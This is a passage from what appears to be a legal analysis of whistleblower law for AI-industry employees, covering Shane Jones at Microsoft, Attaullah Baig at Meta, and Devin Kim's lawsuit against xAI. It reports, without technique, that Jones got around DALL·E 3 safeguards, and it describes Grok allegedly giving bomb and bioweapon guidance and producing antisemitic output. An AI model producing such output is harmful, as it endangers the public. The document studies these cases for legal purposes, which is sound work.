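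The defendant usually has 60 days from receiving the complaint to file the motion. In state court, filing it generally pauses discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Discovery is often the most expensive part of a case. Criticism of how OpenAI handles dangerous technology would easily count as speech on a public issue, so Saunders and Balaji would very probably have satisfied the first step.

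California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants seek early dismissal of suits over protected speech, is less useful against a claim for breach of contract. In *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that the law can apply to such claims, but also said that a person who has validly promised not to speak has in effect given up its protection. A former employee sued for publishing OpenAI's confidential test results could therefore show that the suit arose from protected speech and still lose the motion if OpenAI showed that its contract claim had minimal merit.

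A company could also avoid California's anti-SLAPP law by bringing a federal claim, such as one under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The Ninth Circuit held in *Hilton v. Hallmark Cards* (2010) that the law does not apply to federal claims. A California appeals court held in *Sheppard v. Lightpost Museum Fund* (2006) that it does not apply in private arbitration either. OpenAI's 2024 exit release required disputes to go to arbitration, so employees who had signed it might not have been able to use the anti-SLAPP law at all.

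## Employees of listed companies: Shane Jones at Microsoft and Attaullah Baig at Meta

OpenAI's employees could rarely use Sarbanes-Oxley section 806, because the company was privately held. The section did cover Microsoft and Meta, which are listed. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, warned about an AI image generator in 2023 and 2024. Attaullah Baig, a WhatsApp security manager, warned company leaders in writing about weak security and sued after Meta fired him in 2025, so his lawsuit, though not about AI, is a useful guide to how a court might treat a memo like the one Aschenbrenner sent to OpenAI's board.

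### Jones's warnings about DALL·E 3 and Copilot Designer

Jones was a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft. In early December 2023, while testing on his own initiative, he found a way around some safeguards in DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft also used in Copilot Designer. According to the letters in Jones (2024), *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, he told Microsoft, which instructed him to report the problem to OpenAI himself, and he did.

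On 14 December Jones published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3. He promptly told Microsoft about it, partly because the company had an observer on that board. By his account, his manager then told him that the legal department wanted the letter deleted immediately and would email its reasons. He deleted it, and says he asked for the reasons repeatedly over the next month but never got them.

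On 30 January 2024, Jones wrote about his concerns to two US senators, a member of the House and Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson. He later met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. On 14 February he wrote on an internal forum that Microsoft should take Copilot Designer off the market until it was safe, and the post got more than 70,000 views. On 6 March he wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Fortune (2024) reported that the FTC confirmed it had received the letter but would not comment further.

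Jones complained to the FTC that Microsoft marketed Copilot Designer as safe for everyone, including children, while knowing that it produced harmful images that users had not asked for. The prompt "car accident", for example, sometimes produced sexualised images of women. He had asked the company to add warnings and to change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

In response to the January letter, Microsoft said in a statement reported by GeekWire that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns. It said it had recommended its internal reporting channels to Jones, and that his technique did not get past the filters in its own image products. Jones thought those channels were poor. He told the board that emails to the responsible AI office went to five employees and were not given a tracking number, and that a senior Copilot Designer leader had said the office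 did not forward reports about the product to his team.

Jones still worked at Microsoft when he wrote to the board, and nothing public suggests that the company fired or demoted him afterwards. The only known action against him is the instruction to delete his letter, so whether the law would have protected his job is hypothetical.

### The FTC Act has no retaliation claim

The FTC was a suitable regulator for Jones's complaint because it can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices, take them to court and order them to change. If Microsoft advertised a product as safe for children while knowing it was not, stopping that kind of conduct is part of the agency's job.

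But the FTC Act does not forbid employers from punishing people who give the agency information, and private individuals cannot sue under it. If Microsoft had fired Jones for writing to Khan, the FTC could have used his evidence against the company, but he would have needed another law to get his job back or recover lost wages.

Congress has given more protection to people who report dangerous physical products. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 forbids manufacturers and sellers to retaliate against employees who report safety violations to the employer, the federal government or a state attorney general. If Jones had reported that Microsoft was illegally hiding a fire hazard in its Xbox controllers, the law would have covered both his letter to Ferguson and his complaints to managers. The law probably does not cover an online image generator, because its definition of a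 consumer product centers on physical articles.

### What section 806 would have added for Jones

Section 806 covered both Microsoft and Jones. The FTC, the lawmakers and his managers were all permitted recipients for a report. Microsoft's directors probably were too, because the section also covers reports to people working for the employer who can investigate misconduct. It does not cover reports to a state attorney general, OpenAI's board or LinkedIn readers, so it would probably not have stopped Microsoft from disciplining him for his public letter.

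The subject of his reports is a much bigger problem, because section 806 covers reports of consumer deception only if the deception amounts to one of the frauds it lists.

Wire fraud, the closest fit, requires a scheme to get money or property through material falsehoods, sent electronically, with intent to defraud. Jones could have pointed out that Microsoft had begun selling a $20-a-month subscription, Copilot Pro, that included extra use of the image generator. But many people used Copilot Designer for free, and his letters accused Microsoft of ignoring and failing to disclose a danger, not of tricking anyone out of money. Some courts would also have required the alleged fraud to have a connection with shareholders.

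Jones barely mentioned shareholders. He wrote in his internal post that the images could do irreparable harm to society, customers and "even our shareholders". A product can cost shareholders money without anyone having lied to them, and Microsoft had warned investors in its 2023 annual report that AI systems could generate offensive or harmful content. A court would probably have rejected a section 806 claim based on the letters as he wrote them.

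### Washington State law

California's section 1102.5 would not have helped an employee based in Washington, which has no similar general statute for private companies, but Washington courts do recognise a public policy claim. In *Thompson v. St. Regis Paper* (1984), a manager said his employer had fired him for setting up accounting practices that complied with a federal law against foreign bribery. The state supreme court let his claim proceed because firing someone for that reason would contradict the policy behind the federal law.

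Jones could have made a similar argument from the FTC Act, even though it has no retaliation claim of its own. He could also have cited Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in nearly the same words. The argument would have been stronger than Aschenbrenner's public policy claim in California because Jones complained about what a company told its customers, which both statutes directly address.

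Washington courts also consider how serious the employer's wrongdoing was and whether the employee reported it in a reasonable way. Jones's two months of internal complaints, followed by letters to regulators, would have looked reasonable, but Microsoft could have criticised the LinkedIn letter he published about two weeks after finding the vulnerability. The claim also requires a discharge. In *White v. State* (1997), the state supreme court refused to extend it to a transferred employee, so Jones would probably have had no claim if Microsoft had only demoted him.

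Washington's Silenced No More Act, in force since June 2022, might have filled that gap. It forbids employers to retaliate against employees for disclosing certain kinds of workplace conduct, including conduct "recognized as against a clear mandate of public policy". It does not limit who may receive the disclosure, so it could even cover a LinkedIn post, and it provides at least $10,000 in damages. But the legislature was mainly concerned with harassment, discrimination and wage violations. Microsoft would have argued that selling an unsafe image generator is not workplace conduct, and a court might well have agreed.

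If Microsoft had fired Jones over his letter to the FTC, the public policy claim would have been his best option, with a reasonable chance of success. Microsoft's stock market listing would have made little difference.

### Baig's allegations and Meta's reply

Baig joined WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, in 2021. His 115-page *Complaint for Violations of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Baig, 2025), filed in federal court on 8 September 2025, names Meta and five individuals as defendants, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the head of WhatsApp, Will Cathcart. He could sue individuals because section 806 also binds the officers and employees of a listed company.

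Baig alleged that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that attackers were taking over the accounts of 100,000 users a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). He thought this violated a 2020 FTC order, under which Meta had paid $5 billion and promised stronger privacy protection. In January 2024 he wrote to Zuckerberg and Meta's general counsel about violations of that order and of SEC rules. He accused Meta's central security team of falsifying reports to hide decisions not to fix known risks of data theft.

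In November 2024, Attaullah Baig reported Meta to the SEC, alleging that it had failed to tell investors about serious cybersecurity risks. He told Zuckerberg about the report in December. He then filed a retaliation complaint with OSHA, part of the Labor Department, and informed Meta of it in January 2025. Meta fired him in February, citing poor performance. Baig says that was a pretext and that his bosses had threatened him for years.

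WhatsApp's communications chief, Carl Woog, called this "a familiar playbook" in which someone dismissed for poor performance goes public with distorted claims. Another spokesperson, Zade Alsawah, disputed that Baig had been head of security, saying he was a "level 1 software engineering manager" with several directors above him. According to Bloomberg Government, one of Baig's lawyers gave Bloomberg Law emails in which Meta employees called him head of security. Section 806 protects junior and senior employees alike, so his title matters less legally than it does for publicity.

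The two sides also described the OSHA case differently. Alsawah said the Labor Department had dismissed Baig's complaint. Baig said in his lawsuit that more than 180 days had passed without a final decision. Both can be true, because a dismissal by OSHA is not final if the employee objects and asks for a hearing before an administrative judge. Section 806 lets an employee start a new case in federal court if 180 days pass without a final decision and he did not cause the delay in bad faith. The court does not have to defer to OSHA's findings.

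### How Baig tried to connect weak security with fraud

Baig needed to show that he had reported a type of violation listed in section 806, or reasonably believed he had. Violating an FTC order, however serious, is not on that list, so he had to argue that Meta's security failures also involved fraud or violations of SEC rules.

On 23 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's complaint but allowed him to refile. She found that he had not sufficiently alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosures, and had not provided facts on the elements of securities fraud or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* (Kim, 2026) reported that she also found no connection between his reports and internal accounting controls.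 Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) described his reports as concerning possible violations of the FTC order.

Since December 2023, SEC rules have required listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks. The rules do not require those arrangements to be good, but a company breaks them if it describes its arrangements falsely or leaves out required information. An employee therefore has to compare what the company does with what it told investors.

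The argument about accounting controls is more inventive. Listed companies must keep controls that, among other things, prevent access to company assets without management's permission. The SEC tried to apply this requirement to cybersecurity when it sued SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. Judge Engelmayer rejected the theory on 18 July 2024 (the date given by Cleary Gottlieb), reasoning that the law concerns financial accounting.

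That ruling is especially unhelpful to AI whistleblowers. Model weights are among an AI company's most valuable assets, so a warning that too many people can copy them would have fitted the SEC's theory better than Baig's complaint about user data. Neither Engelmayer's ruling nor Beeler's binds other judges, but an employee would be unwise to rely on the theory now.

The SEC had also accused SolarWinds of securities fraud over a "Security Statement" on its website, which made specific claims about the company's practices. As Jenner & Block explain, Engelmayer allowed that claim but dismissed others based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025, so the claim never went to trial. The ruling still suggests that Baig's first complaint needed a specific public statement about security, facts showing that it was false, and a reason why investors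 would care.

Baig's allegation about falsified security reports came close to describing fraud on investors. But a false internal report deceives managers, and it deceives investors only if the company uses it in what it tells them. Telling the SEC that Meta had kept investors uninformed did not necessarily describe fraud either, because silence alone is usually not fraud.

Beeler's approach may seem strict for a law that requires only a reasonable belief. In *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009), the appeals court whose decisions bind her held that an employee need not cite the right law or prove fraud, but that the complaint must "approximate the basic elements" of securities fraud. Two company lawyers met that standard by telling their boss that a business their employer had bought had apparently hidden a problem with a valuable patent before the sale. They had concluded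 only that the company should investigate, not that anyone had committed fraud, but they had identified who might have misled shareholders and about what. The Labor Department's review board was more lenient in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), holding that employees do not have to describe the elements of fraud at all.

### The fourth complaint and the claims Baig left out

By late October 2026, Meta was asking the court to permanently dismiss the fourth version of Baig's complaint, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. The company argued that he was repeating theories the court had already rejected and still had not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his protected reports. The court did not appear to have ruled on the request as of early December 2026.

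Even if Baig fixes the problem with the subject, what managers knew could still matter. He told Zuckerberg about his SEC report less than two months before Meta fired him, which is suspiciously close. But if less senior managers made the decision without knowing about the report, the timing proves little. Meta could also point out that it cut about 5 percent of its workforce that February in a round aimed at low performers, though it would need evidence that Baig's performance was poor.

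Federal law is more favorable to Baig on motive than California law would be. The US Supreme Court held unanimously in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that an employee suing under section 806 does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate, only that the protected report contributed to the decision. The employer then faces the same burden of proof as under California's section 1102.6.

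California's section 1102.5 would have fit Baig's reports much better. It covers suspected violations of any federal statute, and federal law imposes penalties on companies that violate an FTC order. He also complained about customers' personal data, which California law requires businesses to protect. A report to managers about those failures would very likely have qualified for protection even if it didn't mention investors.

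Yet Baig's original complaint relied on Sarbanes-Oxley, which arbitration may explain. An employer cannot force a section 806 claim into private arbitration, but it can usually do so with a section 1102.5 claim if it has a valid arbitration agreement. Appeals courts have also sent retaliation claims under the Dodd-Frank Act to arbitration. Baig had reported to the SEC before Meta fired him, so he would have met that law's definition of a whistleblower if he reasonably suspected a securities violation. It is not publicly clear whether Baig had signed an arbitration agreement. If he had, he may have had to choose between a difficult legal test in open court and an easier one in a private hearing.

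### The OpenAI memo at a listed company

The table compares Baig's position under section 806 with the one Aschenbrenner would have had if he had worked for a listed AI company and sent its directors the same security memo. The entries for the memo are estimates.

| Element | Security memo at a listed AI company | Baig at Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Employer and person | Covered | Covered |
| Recipient | Probably covered, since directors can order an investigation | Covered: company leaders and the SEC |
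| Subject | Not covered if the memo describes only weak security | Not sufficiently alleged, according to the March 2026 ruling |
| Employer's knowledge | Easy to show, since the company gave him a warning over the memo | Disputed |
| Cause | Arguable | Not yet decided |

If his employer had been listed on a stock market, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would have covered it and defined more clearly who could receive his report. The Act requires the directors on a listed company's audit committee to set up a procedure for receiving complaints about accounting, so a court would be unlikely to treat directors as outsiders. The subject of his report would still have been a problem, and whether he could overcome it would have depended on what he wrote.

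If he wrote only that a foreign intelligence service could easily steal the model weights, the memo would probably not be protected. It would describe a risk to the company, and perhaps to the country, but no deception or breach of an SEC rule. He could add that investors would be alarmed if they knew, but that would show only that the risk was material to them, not that the company had said anything false.

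If he added, "Our annual report says that only a small, vetted group can reach the weights, but hundreds of engineers can," he would probably be protected. The company made a specific statement to investors about one of its main assets, and he has grounds to think it false. He would need to explain why he thought the error was more than an innocent mistake, but he would not need to prove that anyone lied on purpose.

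He might instead have written that intruders had copied the weights and the company had decided to tell nobody. Since December 2023, most listed companies have had to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and they must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The attorney general can let a company delay disclosure for national security reasons. Section 806 protects reports of SEC rule violations even if they don't allege fraud, so he could rely on it if he reasonably believed that the theft was material and the company was breaking the rule. The theft of a leading AI company's weights would very likely meet that standard. It is less clear that a breach like that of OpenAI's internal forum in early 2023 would.

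A retaliation claim can fail even when the employee complained about what the company planned to say in public. *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim* (2026) describes the case of Wirth, an executive at a listed technology company who said he lost his job for warning that it was going to make misleading statements about a product launch. In the months before a conference, he had questioned how soon the product could work in real time. The court rejected his claim. AI researchers often make similar complaints about launch dates and capabilities, and they would be safer if they identified the false statement and explained how it could mislead investors.

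### *Lawson v. FMR* and the private laboratories

Private AI laboratories have close ties with listed companies. In January 2024, the FTC opened an inquiry into the billions of dollars that large technology companies had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic (O'Brien, 2024, *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership*). An employee of a private laboratory might hope that such a tie brings her under section 806, which also forbids retaliation by a listed company's contractors, subcontractors and agents.

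The leading case on contractors involved Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang, who worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds filed reports with the SEC but, like most mutual funds, had no employees. Lawson said she had reported that the managers were overstating their costs, and Zang said he had reported errors in a document meant for the SEC. Both said their employers retaliated against them. The employers argued that section 806 protected only the employees of listed companies and funds, which would have let contractors retaliate against their own employees, though not against a fund's.

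The Supreme Court rejected that argument 6–3 in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). Justice Ginsburg pointed out that contractors rarely have power over a listed company's employees, so the employers' reading would have made the ban on retaliation by contractors nearly useless. Congress had also passed the law after Enron's outside accountants failed to expose its fraud, and wanted people in their position to speak up. If section 806 did not cover the fund managers' employees, nobody in the mutual fund industry who saw such a fraud would have had much protection.

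Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could turn ordinary disputes at small private businesses into federal cases. Her examples included a babysitter whose employer works for a listed company. Ginsburg thought such cases unlikely, and said the Court did not need to decide exactly how far the ruling reached because the Fidelity employees' work was so closely tied to the funds' own reporting. She mentioned a possible limit the government had suggested, that the contractor must be acting in its role as a contractor for the listed company.

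Accountants easily meet that limit. Botta was an auditor at PricewaterhouseCoopers, a private firm that audits listed companies. He told the SEC that his supervisors had overlooked clients' accounting errors to keep their business. His Sarbanes-Oxley claim went to trial, but he lost in July 2021 because he did not prove that the firm had fired him for his complaint, according to Proskauer's *CA Federal Court Dismisses Whistleblower Claims After Bench Trial* (2021).

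A private AI laboratory has much less to do with its partner's accounts. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI did not make OpenAI a contractor, because Microsoft was buying a stake in the company, not hiring it. Their cloud computing agreement did not make OpenAI a contractor either, because Microsoft was the supplier and OpenAI the customer. OpenAI was also not a covered subsidiary, because its finances did not appear in Microsoft's consolidated accounts.

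An OpenAI employee's best argument is that the company licensed its models to Microsoft, which used them in products such as Copilot Designer. OpenAI could reasonably count as a contractor in that role. But lower courts have also looked at whom the alleged fraud harms. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), an employee of a private firm said he had lost his job for reporting that it was overcharging Merck, a listed drug company. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed his claim because Merck was the victim of the alleged fraud and had not deceived its shareholders.

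An OpenAI researcher who reported that her company had given Microsoft false safety results would face the same objection. Her case would be stronger if she knew that Microsoft was using those results, with OpenAI's help, to mislead Microsoft's shareholders. No court is known to have applied *Lawson* to an AI laboratory in this way. Nothing Aschenbrenner has said about his memo suggests that it dealt with Microsoft's statements to shareholders, so OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft would almost certainly not have brought him under section 806.

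## Lawsuits over firings in 2025: Devin Kim at xAI and Robert Gruendel at Figure AI

Two engineers who lost their jobs in September 2025 have asked courts to apply California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, to warnings about AI products, whereas Attaullah Baig's dispute with Meta has mostly tested a federal law about fraud. Devin Kim worked on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and warned that it was racially biased and could help people build weapons. Robert Gruendel led product safety at the start-up Figure AI and warned that its humanoid robots could fracture a skull. Both men worked for private companies in California, so section 1102.5 covers them and their employers. Gruendel has the stronger case, mainly because his colleagues were among the people at risk.

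### Kim's account of his warnings

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He gives his account in *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), the complaint that his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026. Everything in the complaint is an allegation.

In December 2024 xAI promoted Kim to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder. That month, after xAI released an image generator, Kim complained to Ba and to Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that xAI was putting too few resources into safety. In January 2025 he told Hendrycks that Grok could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. He says he also raised this with Ba.

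In June Kim and Hendrycks began to study Grok's political bias and how it treated different racial groups, and Kim warned Ba that the model was biased. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim moved to the safety team full time that month. He also urged Keiran Paster, who led a research team, to test Grok more thoroughly for biological risks and train it to refuse dangerous questions. In August Kim wrote a report on racial discrimination in the model and sent it to xAI's legal department, and Ba received a copy. Kim presented the findings to the head of legal, Lily Lim, and later to Musk.

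By Kim's account, Ba said that "AI safety is useless" and that AI would kill everyone anyway. Musk, however, expected the company to test its models properly. On Friday 12 September Kim updated Musk, who told him that Ba had been unable to name any rubric xAI used to evaluate its models. The following Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room, said the safety project was "not working out", and fired him. Kim had been due to present his work to the company's leaders that week. He wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and got no answer.

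xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). (SpaceX is a defendant because it bought xAI in February 2026.) No later reply appears to have been reported, so Ba's version of the meeting is missing.

### The five claims

Kim is suing for:

1. retaliation under section 1102.5(b);
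2. retaliation under Labor Code section 98.6, which he argues protects the same conduct;
3. wrongful discharge in violation of public policy;
4. unfair competition;
5. breach of the covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten promise in every contract not to cheat the other side of its benefits.

The first three claims are central to the case. The fourth would bring Kim little even if he won, because California's Unfair Competition Law lets a private plaintiff recover money the defendant took from him but not damages, as the state supreme court held in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003). He will therefore probably not get the punitive damages he seeks under that law.

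Kim should have no trouble showing that he reported to people the law covers. Ba had authority over him, Musk had authority over everyone, and a head of legal can investigate a violation. Hendrycks is less certain to qualify, because an outside adviser may not be an employee or have authority over staff, but Ba heard most of the same warnings.

It is harder to show that the law protects what Kim reported. He says he complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". Section 1102.5(b) protects information that the employee reasonably believes discloses a violation, and a prediction does not clearly meet that standard. A court might accept a warning about a violation that is about to happen, since it would make little sense to require employees to wait for the damage. The court would still want to know which law the company was about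 to break, and Kim's lawyers name four laws.

### Weapons information and 18 U.S.C. 842(p)

Congress passed this criminal law in 1999 to deal with people who publish bomb-making instructions. It prohibits teaching or distributing information about explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction with the *intent* that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. A second provision, which Kim cites, prohibits giving the information to someone *knowing* that the recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

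Kim's complaint describes a looser rule than the statute, covering users who xAI "knew or had reason to know" intended violence. The words "had reason to know" are not in the statute. Without the requirement of actual knowledge, the law would threaten chemistry teachers and publishers of military manuals.

If a user asks Grok how to make a pipe bomb without giving a reason, and Grok answers, xAI has probably not broken this law, even if it trained Grok carelessly. If the user writes that he is going to blow up a courthouse, an xAI employee reads the conversation, and the company leaves the account open while Grok keeps helping, then somebody at xAI knows what the user intends, and a prosecutor would have the start of a case. A company that suspects such conversations are taking place and arranges not to look falls between these two cases. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge,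 but the Supreme Court set a demanding test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

Kim warned that Grok could help a user with violent plans, but his complaint does not describe any such user whom xAI knew about. He could be protected even if he misread the criminal statute, since an engineer can reasonably misjudge the mental element of a federal crime. But his belief had to rest on facts, and his facts concerned what the model could do. The weapons warnings were probably not protected reports under section 1102.5(b), though a lenient judge could leave the question to a jury.

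Kim's public policy claim is somewhat better here, because *Green* allows a looser match between the law and the employer's conduct. Kim could argue that Congress plainly does not want anyone handing out instructions for weapons of mass destruction. xAI would answer that Congress chose to punish only those who know or intend what will follow, so the policy goes no further. Still, Kim can cite a law that at least concerns the dangerous information he was worried about, whereas Aschenbrenner had no law on the security of model weights to cite.

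### Government Code section 11549.63

The passage Kim's lawyers quote from this section seems to fit his case closely. It states that "no individual or group should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems, and that the speed of the technology "necessitates proactive guardrails" against bioterrorism, cyberattacks and bias, among other things.

The section does not bind xAI. It is part of the Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, which the legislature passed in 2024 to regulate how state agencies use generative AI, and it appears among the findings that explain why the legislature acted. The word "should" suggests this, since a legislature writes "shall not" when it wants to forbid something. A private company cannot violate a finding, so the section gives Kim little support under 1102.5(b) unless he reasonably mistook it for a rule.

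He also uses the finding for the public policy claim, where it is more useful. A finding is part of a statute, so it arguably gives him the statutory source that *Gantt* requires. It took effect in January 2025, eight months before the firing. However, the legislature mentioned private AI companies' conduct and then imposed duties only on the state, which weakens his argument. A preamble to a law about government agencies also gives a private company little fair notice that it could be sued. A court already inclined to let the claim proceed could cite the section as support, but the section is unlikely to be enough on its own.

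Binding laws against discrimination might have served Kim better. California and federal law forbid employers to discriminate by race in hiring, and in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) a federal judge let a job applicant sue the maker of software that employers used to screen candidates. If Kim had reported that xAI was selling Grok to screen candidates while knowing that it marked down those of one race, he would have described a probable violation. His complaint mentions only the risk of unlawful discrimination "in various areas of public life". Hateful chatbot output about Jews, such as Grok produced in July, usually doesn't violate any American law.

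### The consumer laws

The Consumers Legal Remedies Act forbids businesses from claiming that their goods or services have characteristics or benefits they lack. Kim says he believed xAI was telling consumers that Grok was safe, unbiased and accurate when it was none of these. This is his most promising theory because it concerns something the company was already doing rather than a disaster that might follow.

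One weakness is that the complaint does not quote any statement to consumers that Kim thought was false. The closest it comes is xAI's description of its model as "truth-seeking", which a judge might dismiss as a slogan. A specific claim, such as "we have tested Grok and it treats all racial groups equally", would be much harder to dismiss. The Act also applies only to transactions meant to lead to a sale or lease of goods or services to a consumer, and federal judges have disagreed about whether software counts as either. Kim could rely instead on California's false advertising law, which has neither limit.

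xAI's better objection is that he reported biased outputs, not false advertising. The engineer who tells her manager only that a model is dangerous faces the same difficulty when she happens to know about misleading sales emails. But Kim sent his August report to the legal department and presented it to the company's chief lawyer. People do not usually take a purely technical problem to the lawyers. If the text of the report compares the bias with what xAI was telling its customers, he has probably disclosed a suspected violation. If it contains only test results, he will have to persuade a jury that everyone in the room knew what the company advertised and could see the problem. *Ross* helps him here, because it lets an employee hand over the facts without accusing anyone of a violation.

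The **Unfair Competition Law**, the fourth law on his list, forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The "unlawful" part applies only if xAI was breaking another law. The "fraudulent" part covers statements likely to deceive the public, so Kim would again have to rely on what xAI told its customers.

Some California appeals courts decide whether a practice is unfair to consumers by weighing its harm against its usefulness. Under that test, releasing a chatbot that helps people make anthrax could be unfair, and so illegal, even if no other law forbids it. A state statute would then cover almost everything Kim complained about.

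A court would have reason to resist this argument, because if every harmful business decision might be "unfair", every complaint about one would report a possible violation of a statute. That would erase the line between illegality and bad judgment, which Justice Liu relied on in *Kolla's*. But the wording of section 1102.5(b) does not exclude the Unfair Competition Law. A court would probably compromise by letting an employee rely on that law to report a specific practice that hurts identifiable consumers, but not to complain generally that the company cares too little about safety. Under that approach, Kim's first complaint, about resources, would fail, but the bias report might succeed.

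### Why the European testing rules do not count

Kim alleges in the complaint that Ba tried to get around European safety rules in August 2025, when xAI released a model called Grok Code 1. According to Kim, Ba misrepresented aspects of the model to avoid legally required tests, until Musk intervened. The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply that month.

This is the clearest lawbreaking in the document, but it barely supports a claim under section 1102.5(b), which covers only violations of local, state and federal law. Under that section, an employee in Palo Alto who reports that her company is deceiving EU regulators is in a weaker position than one who reports a violation of the city's building code.

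She could try to recast the European violation as an American one, most obviously wire fraud. In *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court applied the wire fraud statute to smugglers who cheated Canada of money it was owed in liquor taxes. But the Court had held in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) that lying to a regulator to get a licence is not wire fraud, because the licence is not property while the regulator holds it. Lying to avoid a safety test looks more like *Cleveland*. Her claim would be stronger if the company also told American customers that the model had passed.

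Another problem for Kim is that he does not allege in his complaint that he reported the episode to anyone. The episode may help show a jury how Ba felt about safety rules, but xAI cannot have fired Kim for a report he never made.

The same goes for the scandal over sexual images that followed Kim's departure. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he sued months after a global uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others. His lawyers cite the uproar as proof that he was right. Some of those images were plainly illegal, but his complaint doesn't say that he warned about them, and the legal test is what he reasonably believed when he spoke.

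### The 90-day presumption and Ba's reasons

For a firing on 15 September 2025, the period covered by California's presumption of retaliation began on 17 June.

Kim's warnings of December and January came well before the period began. His July conversation with Paster, his August report and his 12 September update to Musk all fall inside it. His June warning to Ba may also fall inside it, but the complaint gives only the month. His lawyers pleaded section 98.6 as well as section 1102.5, and pleading both probably lets a whistleblower claim the presumption.

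The dates therefore favour the bias report, whose subject also gives him the strongest legal claim. Aschenbrenner's memo, by contrast, was months old when OpenAI fired him. But the presumption helps only to show that a protected report caused a firing, so it would not apply if a court decided that none of the reports from that summer was protected.

xAI can rebut the presumption by giving a lawful reason, and after that Kim will need evidence. He has some. He says Ba made and withdrew a series of false accusations during the meeting, and that Hendrycks later told him Ba had kept changing his reason. Juries tend to distrust an employer whose explanation moves. The timing also supplies a motive, since Musk had apparently just questioned Ba's competence in a meeting with Kim, and Kim was about to present to the rest of the leadership.

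That motive could also help xAI's defense. xAI might say that Ba fired a subordinate who was making him look bad in front of Musk, which is petty but not necessarily illegal. Kim would answer that he made Ba look bad by reporting violations. The outcome would depend on whether the jury thought Ba cared about what Kim reported or only about being embarrassed.

xAI would also attack the main witness. Hendrycks joined the dismissal meeting by phone and argued with Ba afterwards, so his evidence matters a great deal. He co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which named Kim as its president the week before the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal. A lawyer for xAI would make sure the jury knew. It does not make Hendrycks's evidence false, and messages from that night, if any exist, could confirm it.

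### The equity that had not vested

Kim's fifth claim is that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. He faces a difficult precedent in *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), where the California Supreme Court held that an at-will employee cannot use the covenant of good faith to challenge the firing itself, because the employer never promised to keep him. In a footnote, the court left a narrow opening for claims that the firing was a pretext to cheat the employee of another benefit he was clearly entitled to, "such as compensation already earned".

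Unvested equity is not quite that, and xAI could cite *Schachter*, the restricted stock case. Kim can reply that Schachter resigned before his shares vested, while xAI prevented Kim from finishing the work. He still has to show that the equity was a reason for the firing. The complaint does not give the number of shares, the vesting schedule or the next vesting date. If his equity vested every month, a firing on any day would have stopped some of it, so the timing would not show a motive. A large block due to vest in the last week of September would be much stronger evidence.

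Kim may not need the good faith claim. If he wins under section 1102.5, he can seek the equity as part of his losses from the retaliation, without proving that anyone at xAI had the equity in mind. The sum could be large, because SpaceX was days away from a planned stock market listing when he sued. The good faith claim is mainly a fallback in case a court finds that his reports were not protected, and it pays less. In *Foley*, the same 1988 decision that rejected a branch manager's public policy claim, the court held that breaching the covenant of good faith in an employment contract leads only to contract damages, which exclude emotional distress and punitive damages.

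### Gruendel's warnings about Figure's robots

Gruendel started at Figure in October 2024. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes his complaint at length. According to the complaint, he found in his first week that the company had no formal way to keep the robots safe, assess their risks or record incidents. The chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved a safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements.

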